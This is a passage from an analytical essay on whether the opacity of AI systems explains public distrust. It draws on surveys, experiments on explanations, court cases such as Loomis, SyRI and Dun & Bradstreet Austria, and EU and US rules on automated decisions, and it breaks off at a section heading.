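*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American adults. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because these can be badly wrong. In all five surveys, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of mostly concerned to mostly excited people was about two to one.

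Pew asked people for an overall verdict on AI, so we can't tell from the answers how much opacity contributes to their concern. A lorry driver who expects to lose his job to AI and a patient who resents an unexplained diagnosis would both say they were more concerned than excited.

People may distrust companies' use of AI for reasons other than opacity. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. In the same survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Someone who expects a company to replace her with AI has a reason to distrust the company even if it publishes a model that is easy to understand.

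*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest international survey of trust in recent years, which 48,340 people in 47 countries answered online in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Respondents had more faith in the systems' technical ability than in their safety or their effects on society. The concerns listed in the report include job loss, cyberattacks, false information, loss of privacy and less human contact. Opacity is not on the list, though about half of respondents felt that they did not understand AI.

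The survey's full report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), also presents a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor was people's view of institutions, meaning whether they thought laws and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that build and use AI. The benefits people expected came next. Knowledge of AI also predicted trust, but less strongly.

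This suggests that the public cares more about who controls AI than about how it works. But the survey shows only that these attitudes are correlated, and a trusting person may think well of AI, the law and large companies alike. KPMG also sells advice on the kind of corporate safeguards the report recommends.

Comparisons between countries give another reason to doubt that complexity explains much of the distrust. Neural networks are equally hard to interpret in every country, yet Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Trust in government varies even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 81% of people in Singapore trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

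Trust in AI has also changed while the models remained opaque. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 17 of the 47 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Two years later, people in most of the 17 were less willing to rely on AI, though they reported understanding it about as well as before. The report suggests that they had used it more and noticed its mistakes. Opacity could still lower trust by a similar amount everywhere, which these surveys would not detect.

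### A billion users

People use AI much more than they say they trust it. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. A month later, PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* that more than a billion people used Google's Gemini app every month. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

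Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of people used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. These people rely on AI for something, but they may not trust it with much. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe risks only a bad dinner, and someone who asks it for a quotation can check the source. An employee may use it because her manager told her to.

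American surveys show the same gap. In a Quinnipiac University poll that AI Directory (2026) summarises, 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% trusted the information it gave them most or almost all of the time. YouGov found that 68% would never trust AI to act on their behalf unless they could review each action.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. They were much less comfortable with AI that made decisions about them. Wide use is therefore poor evidence that people don't mind opacity. They may accept it in a tool they can check or ignore but object to it in a system that refuses them a loan.

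### A rash and a photograph

Experiments can change one thing that people know about a system and leave the rest alone. In the American survey by Bracic and colleagues, 3,000 adults imagined going to a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth photographs the rash, and an AI system makes an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits with randomly chosen features, picked one visit from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The main results were as follows:

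| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.325 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.248 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +0.184 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +0.119 |
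| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration | No approval | +0.111 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +0.111 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +0.078 |

The figure for a clinician means that people chose about 59% of the visits that included one and 41% of those without one. Trust ratings followed almost the same pattern as the choices.

The survey shows that people's trust in a diagnosis can change a great deal even when they learn nothing about how the AI reached it, though it did not test explanations. If a clinic's network performs well, the clinic could start building patients' trust in it by telling them how well it performs.

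A clinician's presence also mattered more than any certificate. But Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians have limited ability to oversee medical AI. Patients may therefore be trusting a safeguard that gives them little protection.

### Ninety studies of explanation and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The abstract calls this moderate, but the paper's own scale classes anything below 0.3 as weak. A correlation of 0.2 means that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

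The results also varied across studies by much more than chance would produce. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation could plausibly be almost zero in some settings and almost 0.4 in others. The average also combines results for readable models with results for post hoc explanations. And a correlation does not show which attitude came first, since people who already trust a system may be more likely to find its explanations clear.

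One of the projects that Atf and Lewis describe gave residents of a district in Vienna a digital tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated detailed explanations of the calculation, but these hardly affected their trust in the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had made it, rather than a profit-seeking company.

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a larger study, also found no apparent effect of explainability on trust. It analysed answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries about algorithms used for trivial and for serious decisions. People with a better understanding of statistics trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, perhaps because they knew more about what could go wrong. The participants had an average age of 26 and may not represent the public in any of the 20 countries.

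### When the computer says no

Explanations seem to matter more when a government office has refused or accused someone. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested two imagined cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The experiments separated *accessibility*, whether people can get access to the algorithm, from *explainability*, whether they get an explanation of its decision. Making an algorithm accessible ends secrecy, but it doesn't help an applicant who can't understand the algorithm.

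Explainability raised trust more than accessibility did. It also raised trust in the human official who made the decision. But the effects were not robust across the two cases, so an explanation might reassure a visa applicant more than someone suspected of fraud, or the reverse.

*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the research in China. Explanations again raised trust, and their effect was larger in decisions that left officials more discretion. Accessibility also affected trust, unlike in the original. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

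These experiments are the best evidence that opacity lowers public trust, because the researchers controlled who got an explanation. They are weaker evidence that opacity lowers trust by itself, because explanations may also affect how applicants judge the decision. An applicant who gets reasons may conclude that the office handled her case carefully and probably got it right, while an applicant who gets none may suspect a mistake.

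### More information, less trust

Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, describes a 2016 experiment in which people had something real at stake. In an online course, 103 learners submitted essays that other learners graded. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or careless graders. One group saw only the final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the explanation together with the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was:

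| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners got about the grade they expected, the amount of information made no reliable difference to their trust. Among disappointed learners, the short explanation raised trust to the level of the other learners, and the additional detail lowered it again. Kizilcec suggests that the detail confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. An effect that depends on disappointment would help explain why studies of explanation disagree, since few record whether people got the result they hoped for.

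Each group had only 30 to 39 learners before it was split by grade. One of the four questions in the trust score was about how well learners understood the grading, so an explanation could have raised the score without making anyone more willing to rely on the system.

The third group may not have made a mistake. Suppose a learner's classmates gave her essay 8, 8, 9 and 9, and the algorithm rated them as lenient graders and lowered her grade to 7. Seeing those numbers gives her a specific adjustment to question, where before she had only a disappointing grade. If the adjustment was wrong, the extra information rightly lowered her trust in the system.

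### Trusted less for being honest

People can also lose others' trust by admitting that they used AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned he had graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers admitted using it. Adding that a person had reviewed the AI's output did not prevent the drop. But people lost even more trust when a third party revealed their use of AI.

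Schilke and Reimann found that the drop was smaller, but still present, among people who thought AI highly accurate. Fear of mistakes is therefore probably part of the reason, and suspicion that the person took a shortcut may be another. Neither has much to do with opacity, because the participants judged the person who used AI, and nobody compared a readable system with an unreadable one. The penalty also depends on the setting. In the Duke University experiment with patients' messages, telling patients that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction only slightly.

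Still, these experiments show that people's trust can be a poor guide to who deserves it. A professor who admits to grading with AI is more honest than one who does so and keeps quiet, yet students trust the honest one less unless someone exposes the other.

### Trust in the right places

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. This means trusting the trustworthy and withholding trust from everyone else. In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill gave the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and lost their money.

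Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients go to clinics with a reliable network and 200 go to clinics with an unreliable one, and half of each group trust the network. Of the 500 patients who trust it, 400 are right to do so. Now suppose all the clinics hand out an attractive leaflet about how their AI works, and trust rises to 80% in both groups. Now 800 patients trust the network, and 640 of them are right to do so. The share who are right is still 80%, but the number relying on an unreliable network has risen from 100 to 160.

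If the clinics had instead published accurate test results, trust might have risen to 80% where the network was reliable and fallen to 20% where it was not. Then 680 patients would have trusted their network, and 94% of them would have been right to. The leaflet produced more trust, but a smaller share of it was justified.

O'Neill also pointed out, in the 2002 Reith Lectures *A Question of Trust*, that people don't need trust where they have proof. Nobody has to take it on trust that 5 × 11 is 55. People need trust when they cannot check everything for themselves. Atf and Lewis make the same assumption when they describe trust as a decision to rely on something that one cannot fully understand, predict or control. On this view, opacity cannot rule out trust, because a patient who could check all of the network's outputs would not need to trust it.

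A patient needs evidence that her trust is well placed, and an unreadable model gives her less of it. But even a readable scoring rule at a skin clinic does not show how many melanomas it misses, so she depends on somebody's tests whichever system the clinic uses. She can reasonably trust a barely tested network less than a barely tested rule, because a fault is less likely to go unnoticed in the rule. That reason weakens as independent people test the network more thoroughly on patients like her.

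Secrecy gives people a better reason for distrust than complexity does. A company whose neural network did well in tests would normally want to publish the results, so people can fairly take silence as a bad sign, even if companies sometimes have other reasons for it. People can't draw a similar conclusion from complexity, because good and bad networks are equally hard to interpret.

A finding by Bracic and colleagues fits this reasoning. Some of the imaginary visits used an AI system trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people. Participants liked these visits no less than visits with no information about the training data. They may have assumed the worst when told nothing, or they may not have cared about this particular flaw.

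An institution can offer evidence of its trustworthiness without explaining its system. O'Neill's example in the 2013 talk was a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to trust it even if they know nothing about how it makes or buys its socks. The skin clinic could offer a free examination by a dermatologist to anyone who doubts the network's result, which would be expensive for the clinic if the network were often wrong.

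### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that the patient cannot trust the network at all, however good the evidence, because a network has no goodwill. Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* distinguished trust, which depends on someone's goodwill, from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had not been counting on his goodwill.

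Joshua Hatherley applied this distinction to medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020). He argued that AI systems can be reliable and relied on, but not trustworthy or trusted. If patients come to rely on AI instead of their doctors' judgment, the doctor-patient relationship could lose some of the trust it was based on.

This is a serious worry about medicine, but opacity is not the cause. The four-line scoring rule has no goodwill either, and a patient whose doctor only added up its points would have the same complaint. A network that could explain every output perfectly would still have no goodwill toward her. Hatherley's argument gives patients a reason to want a doctor who takes an interest in them, whichever system the doctor uses.

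It also suggests that many survey answers about "trust in AI" are about trust in people. Someone who says she trusts her clinic's AI system may mean that she trusts the clinic to have chosen a good one and to look after her if it fails. The people in Singapore who cared most about the doctor being accountable for an AI system's suggestions seem to have wanted this kind of assurance.

### Explanations that only reassure

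If explanations raise trust, companies and governments will be tempted to supply whichever explanations raise it most. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two Dutch experiments that suggest this might be easy. The researchers built a mock version of a system the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In the first experiment, 717 people received either no explanation, an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons, or both. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The paper suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

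That response makes some sense, since an office that explains its decisions may also be more careful in other ways. But a careless office can easily produce explanations too. A language model could write a courteous paragraph to every refused applicant without any information about why the system refused them, and the applicants could not tell it from a real explanation. In the experiments on overseers, people often accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation.

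People also tend to trust an output that agrees with them. Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 80 people, including teenage patients, caregivers, clinicians and developers, about systems that use phone and wearable data to infer a patient's mental state. When they discussed what would make an output trustworthy, 22 mentioned agreement with other sources they trusted and 17 mentioned agreement with their own beliefs or experience. Eleven wanted clear criteria for the classification, and seven wanted to see which variables had contributed.

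The interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but Rai and colleagues point out a real danger. A system adds little when it agrees with a doctor and can help her most when she is wrong. If she trusts it only when it agrees with her, she will ignore it when it could correct her. An explanation that cites the reasons she already favours could make this worse.

Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues' observation that interpretable models "do not necessarily engender or facilitate trust" and can produce distrust instead. Rudin and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because an interpretable model helps people decide whether to trust it. Researchers could test whether other explanations also help by giving people a good system and a bad one, both with explanations, and checking whether the explanations widen the gap in trust between them. An experiment with only one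 system can show that trust increased, but not whether the increase was warranted.

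## When has the law treated opacity itself as the fault?

Someone who doubts an explanation, or never got one, can sometimes go to court. Judges usually ask whether a decision was wrong, but in four cases from the United States and Europe, the complaint was that people could not check or understand how a system had assessed them, whether or not the assessment was correct.

### A prison sentence and a secret score

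Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the proprietary risk tool that Lazar discusses. COMPAS rates defendants from one to ten by comparing them with people who have similar histories, and it rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he refused probation. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

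Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, mainly because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated the tool's weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate. His lawyer conceded that Loomis would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis, reasoning that opacity had disadvantaged him very little. He had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers behind them, including the number of times police had arrested him (12). He could correct any wrong answer and offer other evidence that the scores were too high. The judge had seen the same report.

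But a person can check every answer and still miss an error in the score. If a programmer had accidentally doubled the weight of each arrest, Loomis would have confirmed that 12 was the right number of arrests and missed the mistake. Secrecy also hindered his separate complaint that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides could not agree on whether it counted being male as a risk or only compared men with other men. The court allowed the practice anyway because it thought considering sex made the predictions more accurate.

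Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a serious problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must carry a warning that the developer has withheld the weights and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. Loomis's judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given them "little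 or no weight". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

The case was about secrecy and may have had nothing to do with complexity. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that finding is right, Wisconsin could have used a readable rule without losing accuracy.

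### Teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to score its teachers between 2011 and 2015. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If a teacher's students progressed by 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.2, she would score −2.5 and the district would rate her "well below" average. With a standard error of 2, she would score −1.5 and be rated only "below". The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

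SAS, the company that made EVAAS, kept the program's code secret, and Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how it calculated a score. Nine teachers and their union sued, and the district asked a federal court to dismiss their claims without a trial.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith let one claim go ahead, which concerned procedural due process. This is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something that belongs to a person, in this case a job. Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after laboratory tests found cocaine in their urine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples had been destroyed and the men could not have them retested. Smith held that teachers likewise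 needed a chance to test the accuracy of their scores.

Smith did not ask the teachers to show that any score was wrong. The district admitted that mistakes could happen and that it would not promptly correct them, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district. That would cost money and might change every other teacher's score. A teacher could therefore verify her own score only if she had the data behind everyone else's. Smith wrote that without SAS's equations and code, the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge".

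This is the strongest American support for treating opacity as a fault in itself, but the teachers had lost the ability to check a calculation, which would not necessarily have required understanding it. If SAS had used a neural network and handed over the weights and the data, an expert could have rerun it and confirmed that it gave the same score, without being able to say why. The teachers' expert failed to reproduce the scores despite having much more access to the code than any teacher had. That might suggest that complexity was also a barrier, but SAS was still withholding information, so secrecy is enough to explain the failure.

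Smith also rejected the teachers' claim that the system was too vague to tell them how to get a better score. He thought it was enough for the district to warn them that they could lose their jobs over a low score and to describe the method in general terms. Vredenburgh's argument covers the ability both to correct mistakes and to plan, but Smith was willing to protect only the first.

His ruling was not a final judgment on the system, and the two sides settled later that year. The AFT, the national teachers' union, announced that the district had agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses.

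### A fraud detector that the court could not inspect

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud. It could combine 17 categories of records, including people's work, tax, property and housing records. The system gave people points for each sign of possible fraud, and anyone whose total passed a threshold could become the subject of a risk report. The government could keep a report for up to two years, and the law did not require it to tell the person.

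Several organisations and two private citizens sued. The government refused to disclose the signs it was looking for, even to the judges, because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said only that SyRI used a simple decision tree to find discrepancies in existing records, such as when two people claim benefits at separate addresses but live together. The judges couldn't verify this description. They did accept that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, although the law would have permitted it. The system the government kept secret was therefore apparently quite easy to understand.

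In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court struck down the law behind SyRI. The judges agreed that fraud was a pressing problem, but held that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such an intrusion into private life. They could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had led to it. They also could not tell whether SyRI was treating poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, which worried them because the government had used it only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

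The judges also thought that even people SyRI had cleared had a complaint, because those people couldn't know whether the government had handled their data properly. None of the other three rulings comes so close to a finding that opacity is wrong by itself, since these people suffered no bad decision. But they did lose control over their personal information, and would have lost it even if the hidden rule had been four lines long.

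Besides the law's opacity, the Hague District Court objected that the government could combine so much data without an independent review beforehand. The court also left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for the public's lack of insight into the model. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, so the judgment is final.

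Loomis at least knew that he had a score and what it was, which may partly explain why the Wisconsin court was more willing than the Dutch judges to tolerate secrecy.

### A phone contract for ten euros

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. But the score Dun & Bradstreet showed her suggested that her credit was very good. The firm told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

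She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based *solely* on automated processing, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or they have explicitly agreed to it. If the decision relies on a contract or their agreement, they can still ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

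A credit firm can be making an automated decision even when it only supplies a number to the phone company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

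In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation", because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A company must describe in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, because most people could do nothing with it. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

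The dispute arose from secrecy, but the CJEU also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. A lender therefore can't reply that nobody understands its neural network. The judges wrote that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which a lender can do even with an opaque model. Suppose a bank's network rejects an applicant whose debts equal 45% of her income. The bank can run the network again with lower debts and tell her that it would have accepted her at 30%. She then knows what to aim for, even though nobody knows why the network works that way.

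The requirement to describe the principles *actually* applied may rule out some other shortcuts, such as Vredenburgh's idea of explaining a network with a simpler model that usually, but not always, agrees with it.

The case also supports the complaint in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that a right to explanation leaves too much work to individuals. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had either failed to give the woman meaningful information or failed to justify withholding it. More than five years later, she was still trying to have that decision enforced.

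### What the AI Act requires, and when

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer looks at the network's score and then makes her own decision, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 22. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap, but some of its most relevant rules do not apply yet.

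The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, and an annex to the Act lists these uses, which include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Four articles bear directly on opacity:

| Article | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
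|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers must make high-risk systems clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the outputs, and must supply instructions | Postponed |
| 14 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them | Postponed |
| 50 | Developers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, and must mark AI-generated content | Applies |
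| 86 | Organisations must explain significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems | Probably has no practical effect yet |

The postponement comes from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation published on 24 July 2026. It came into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official text, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the annex. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, gives 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

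Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte describe the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it may formally have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them has been postponed. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably be told that no system counts as high-risk yet.

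None of these articles bans unreadable models. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it properly. The maker of the skin clinic's network might satisfy it by telling doctors how many lesions with a given score turn out to be cancerous, and how badly the network performs on transplant patients. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or stop the system. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, which resembles the second opinion Kempt and Nagel recommend.

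Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision". A bank that used its network only as Buijsman recommends could comply by telling an applicant that the network had marked her file for review and that an officer had refused her because of her debts. The article wouldn't help a patient at the skin clinic, because it covers only the uses listed in the annex, and a diagnostic network normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. Article 50 probably wouldn't help her either, because only her doctor interacts with the network.

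### Notices to patients and borrowers

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, a general law on AI, gives patients the right to know when AI is used in their care and leaves the final decision to the doctor. American consent doctrine usually doesn't require doctors to disclose that they used AI. The Italian law faults doctors for concealing the use of AI but not for being unable to explain its output, so a doctor can comply in one sentence, and the patient may still have no idea why an AI system flagged her mole.

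American law is more demanding about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. Regulation B explicitly rejects the answer that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank in the earlier example, which could tell a refused applicant only that her score was too low, would therefore be breaking American law even if the score was accurate.

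The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from this duty. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, not from guidance.

The notice can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that two years was too short. An applicant who reads that can correct a wrong date but does not learn how long to wait before applying again. The comparison suggested by the CJEU would be more useful to her for planning.

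A lender that uses a scoring rule can take its reasons directly from the rule, while one that uses a neural network has to rely on a post hoc explanation. The law requires accurate reasons, but the applicant cannot tell whether hers are accurate.

### When a human overseer makes a bad system acceptable

Many laws try to make automated decisions safer by requiring a person to be involved. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that most of them require oversight that people cannot provide. Studies suggest that people are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's outputs and at deciding when to override them. Green's more serious charge is that these policies do harm by making officials and the public feel that a faulty system is safe, and by letting the agency and the vendor shift the blame to the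 person assigned to oversee it.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed a score calculated by a secret method, partly because judges would see a list of warnings and weigh the score against other evidence. Nobody had tested whether judges who read such warnings rely less on inaccurate scores. In the hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw heat maps of what influenced a biased model's output still did worse than they had without AI. Written warnings may not help judges any more than the heat maps helped clinicians.

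The GDPR could create a similar problem. If Article 22 doesn't apply to decisions that involve a human, a bank has a reason to employ someone to approve the network's refusals. European data protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count, but an applicant can't easily find out how long the officer spent on her file.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the decision. This is a sensible demand, and Article 14 falls short of it. The article requires developers to make effective oversight possible, but an overseer who can override a system may still hardly ever catch its mistakes.

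Green's criticism does not show that opacity is the problem, because a law requiring human oversight of readable models could give the same false reassurance. In the flat-pricing experiments, people who could read the model's formula were worse at correcting its biggest mistake. The criticism also does not show that people should be removed from these decisions. A refused applicant may need someone with the power to look at new evidence, even if that person would be useless at catching the network's errors unprompted.

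### Should the law ask for justification instead?

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that the long debate about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation was misguided. They think the law should instead make institutions justify their systems, and that the kind of explanation required should depend on who owes a justification to whom. A regulator might need to know why a bank chose to predict missed payments rather than hardship, and what data it used. A technical explanation of one refusal, sent to the customer, would not help the regulator much.

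Gillis and Simons blame a preoccupation with privacy, which leads lawmakers to treat automated decisions as a matter between a company and each individual whose data it holds. The harm often comes from choices that affect thousands of people, few of whom will see enough cases to notice a pattern. Muralidharan and Savulescu also prefer justification to explanation, but by justification they mean evidence that a particular decision was correct, whereas Gillis and Simons want institutions to answer for the whole system over time.

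The SyRI case fits this proposal better than the Austrian one does. Although the Dutch claimants relied on a right to privacy, most of them were organisations, and they challenged the whole scheme rather than any one report. The judges struck down the law for everyone when they could not find out how the government had validated its model or whether it treated some groups unfairly. The Austrian case might end with one customer learning why she was refused a phone contract.

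But Dun & Bradstreet could have justified its general method to a regulator, with excellent test results, and still have been wrong about the Austrian customer. The information she received described her credit as very good, while the phone company had been told it was bad. She was the person most likely to notice a mistake, but she needed an explanation of her own score to do so.

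## Can testing, certification and appeal replace understanding?

People usually want an explanation so they can act on it. The Austrian customer needed one to correct a mistake about her credit, and the student applying to GOV-1 needed one to choose her courses. If they could do these things without understanding the system, its opacity would harm them much less.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

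Mathematics has an almost perfect substitute for understanding. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both formulas become enormous for larger tables, but mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

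Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Someone who can't follow the argument may still want to know why the result is true, but she can accept it if she trusts Lean and knows that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. She doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Even an AI that produced 99 bad proofs for every good one would be useful, because Lean would reject the bad ones.

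Most decisions about people have no equivalent of Lean. An applicant's records can't prove whether she will repay a loan, because that depends partly on whether she keeps her job next year. Other decisions involve a disputed standard. No program can check that a liver went to the right patient until people agree whether that means the sickest patient or the one likely to live longest. A checker also takes the records as given, so it can't detect that a payment marked as missed actually arrived.

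A few decisions come closer to being checkable one by one. If the law grants a benefit to everyone over 66 with an income below a fixed sum, a program can check every award, but an office with such a clear rule doesn't need a neural network. At the skin clinic, a biopsy can check the network's answer about one mole, but it leaves a scar, so doctors do it only for moles that worry them. For most other outputs, people have to rely on how well the system has done in other cases.

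### What tests and certificates miss

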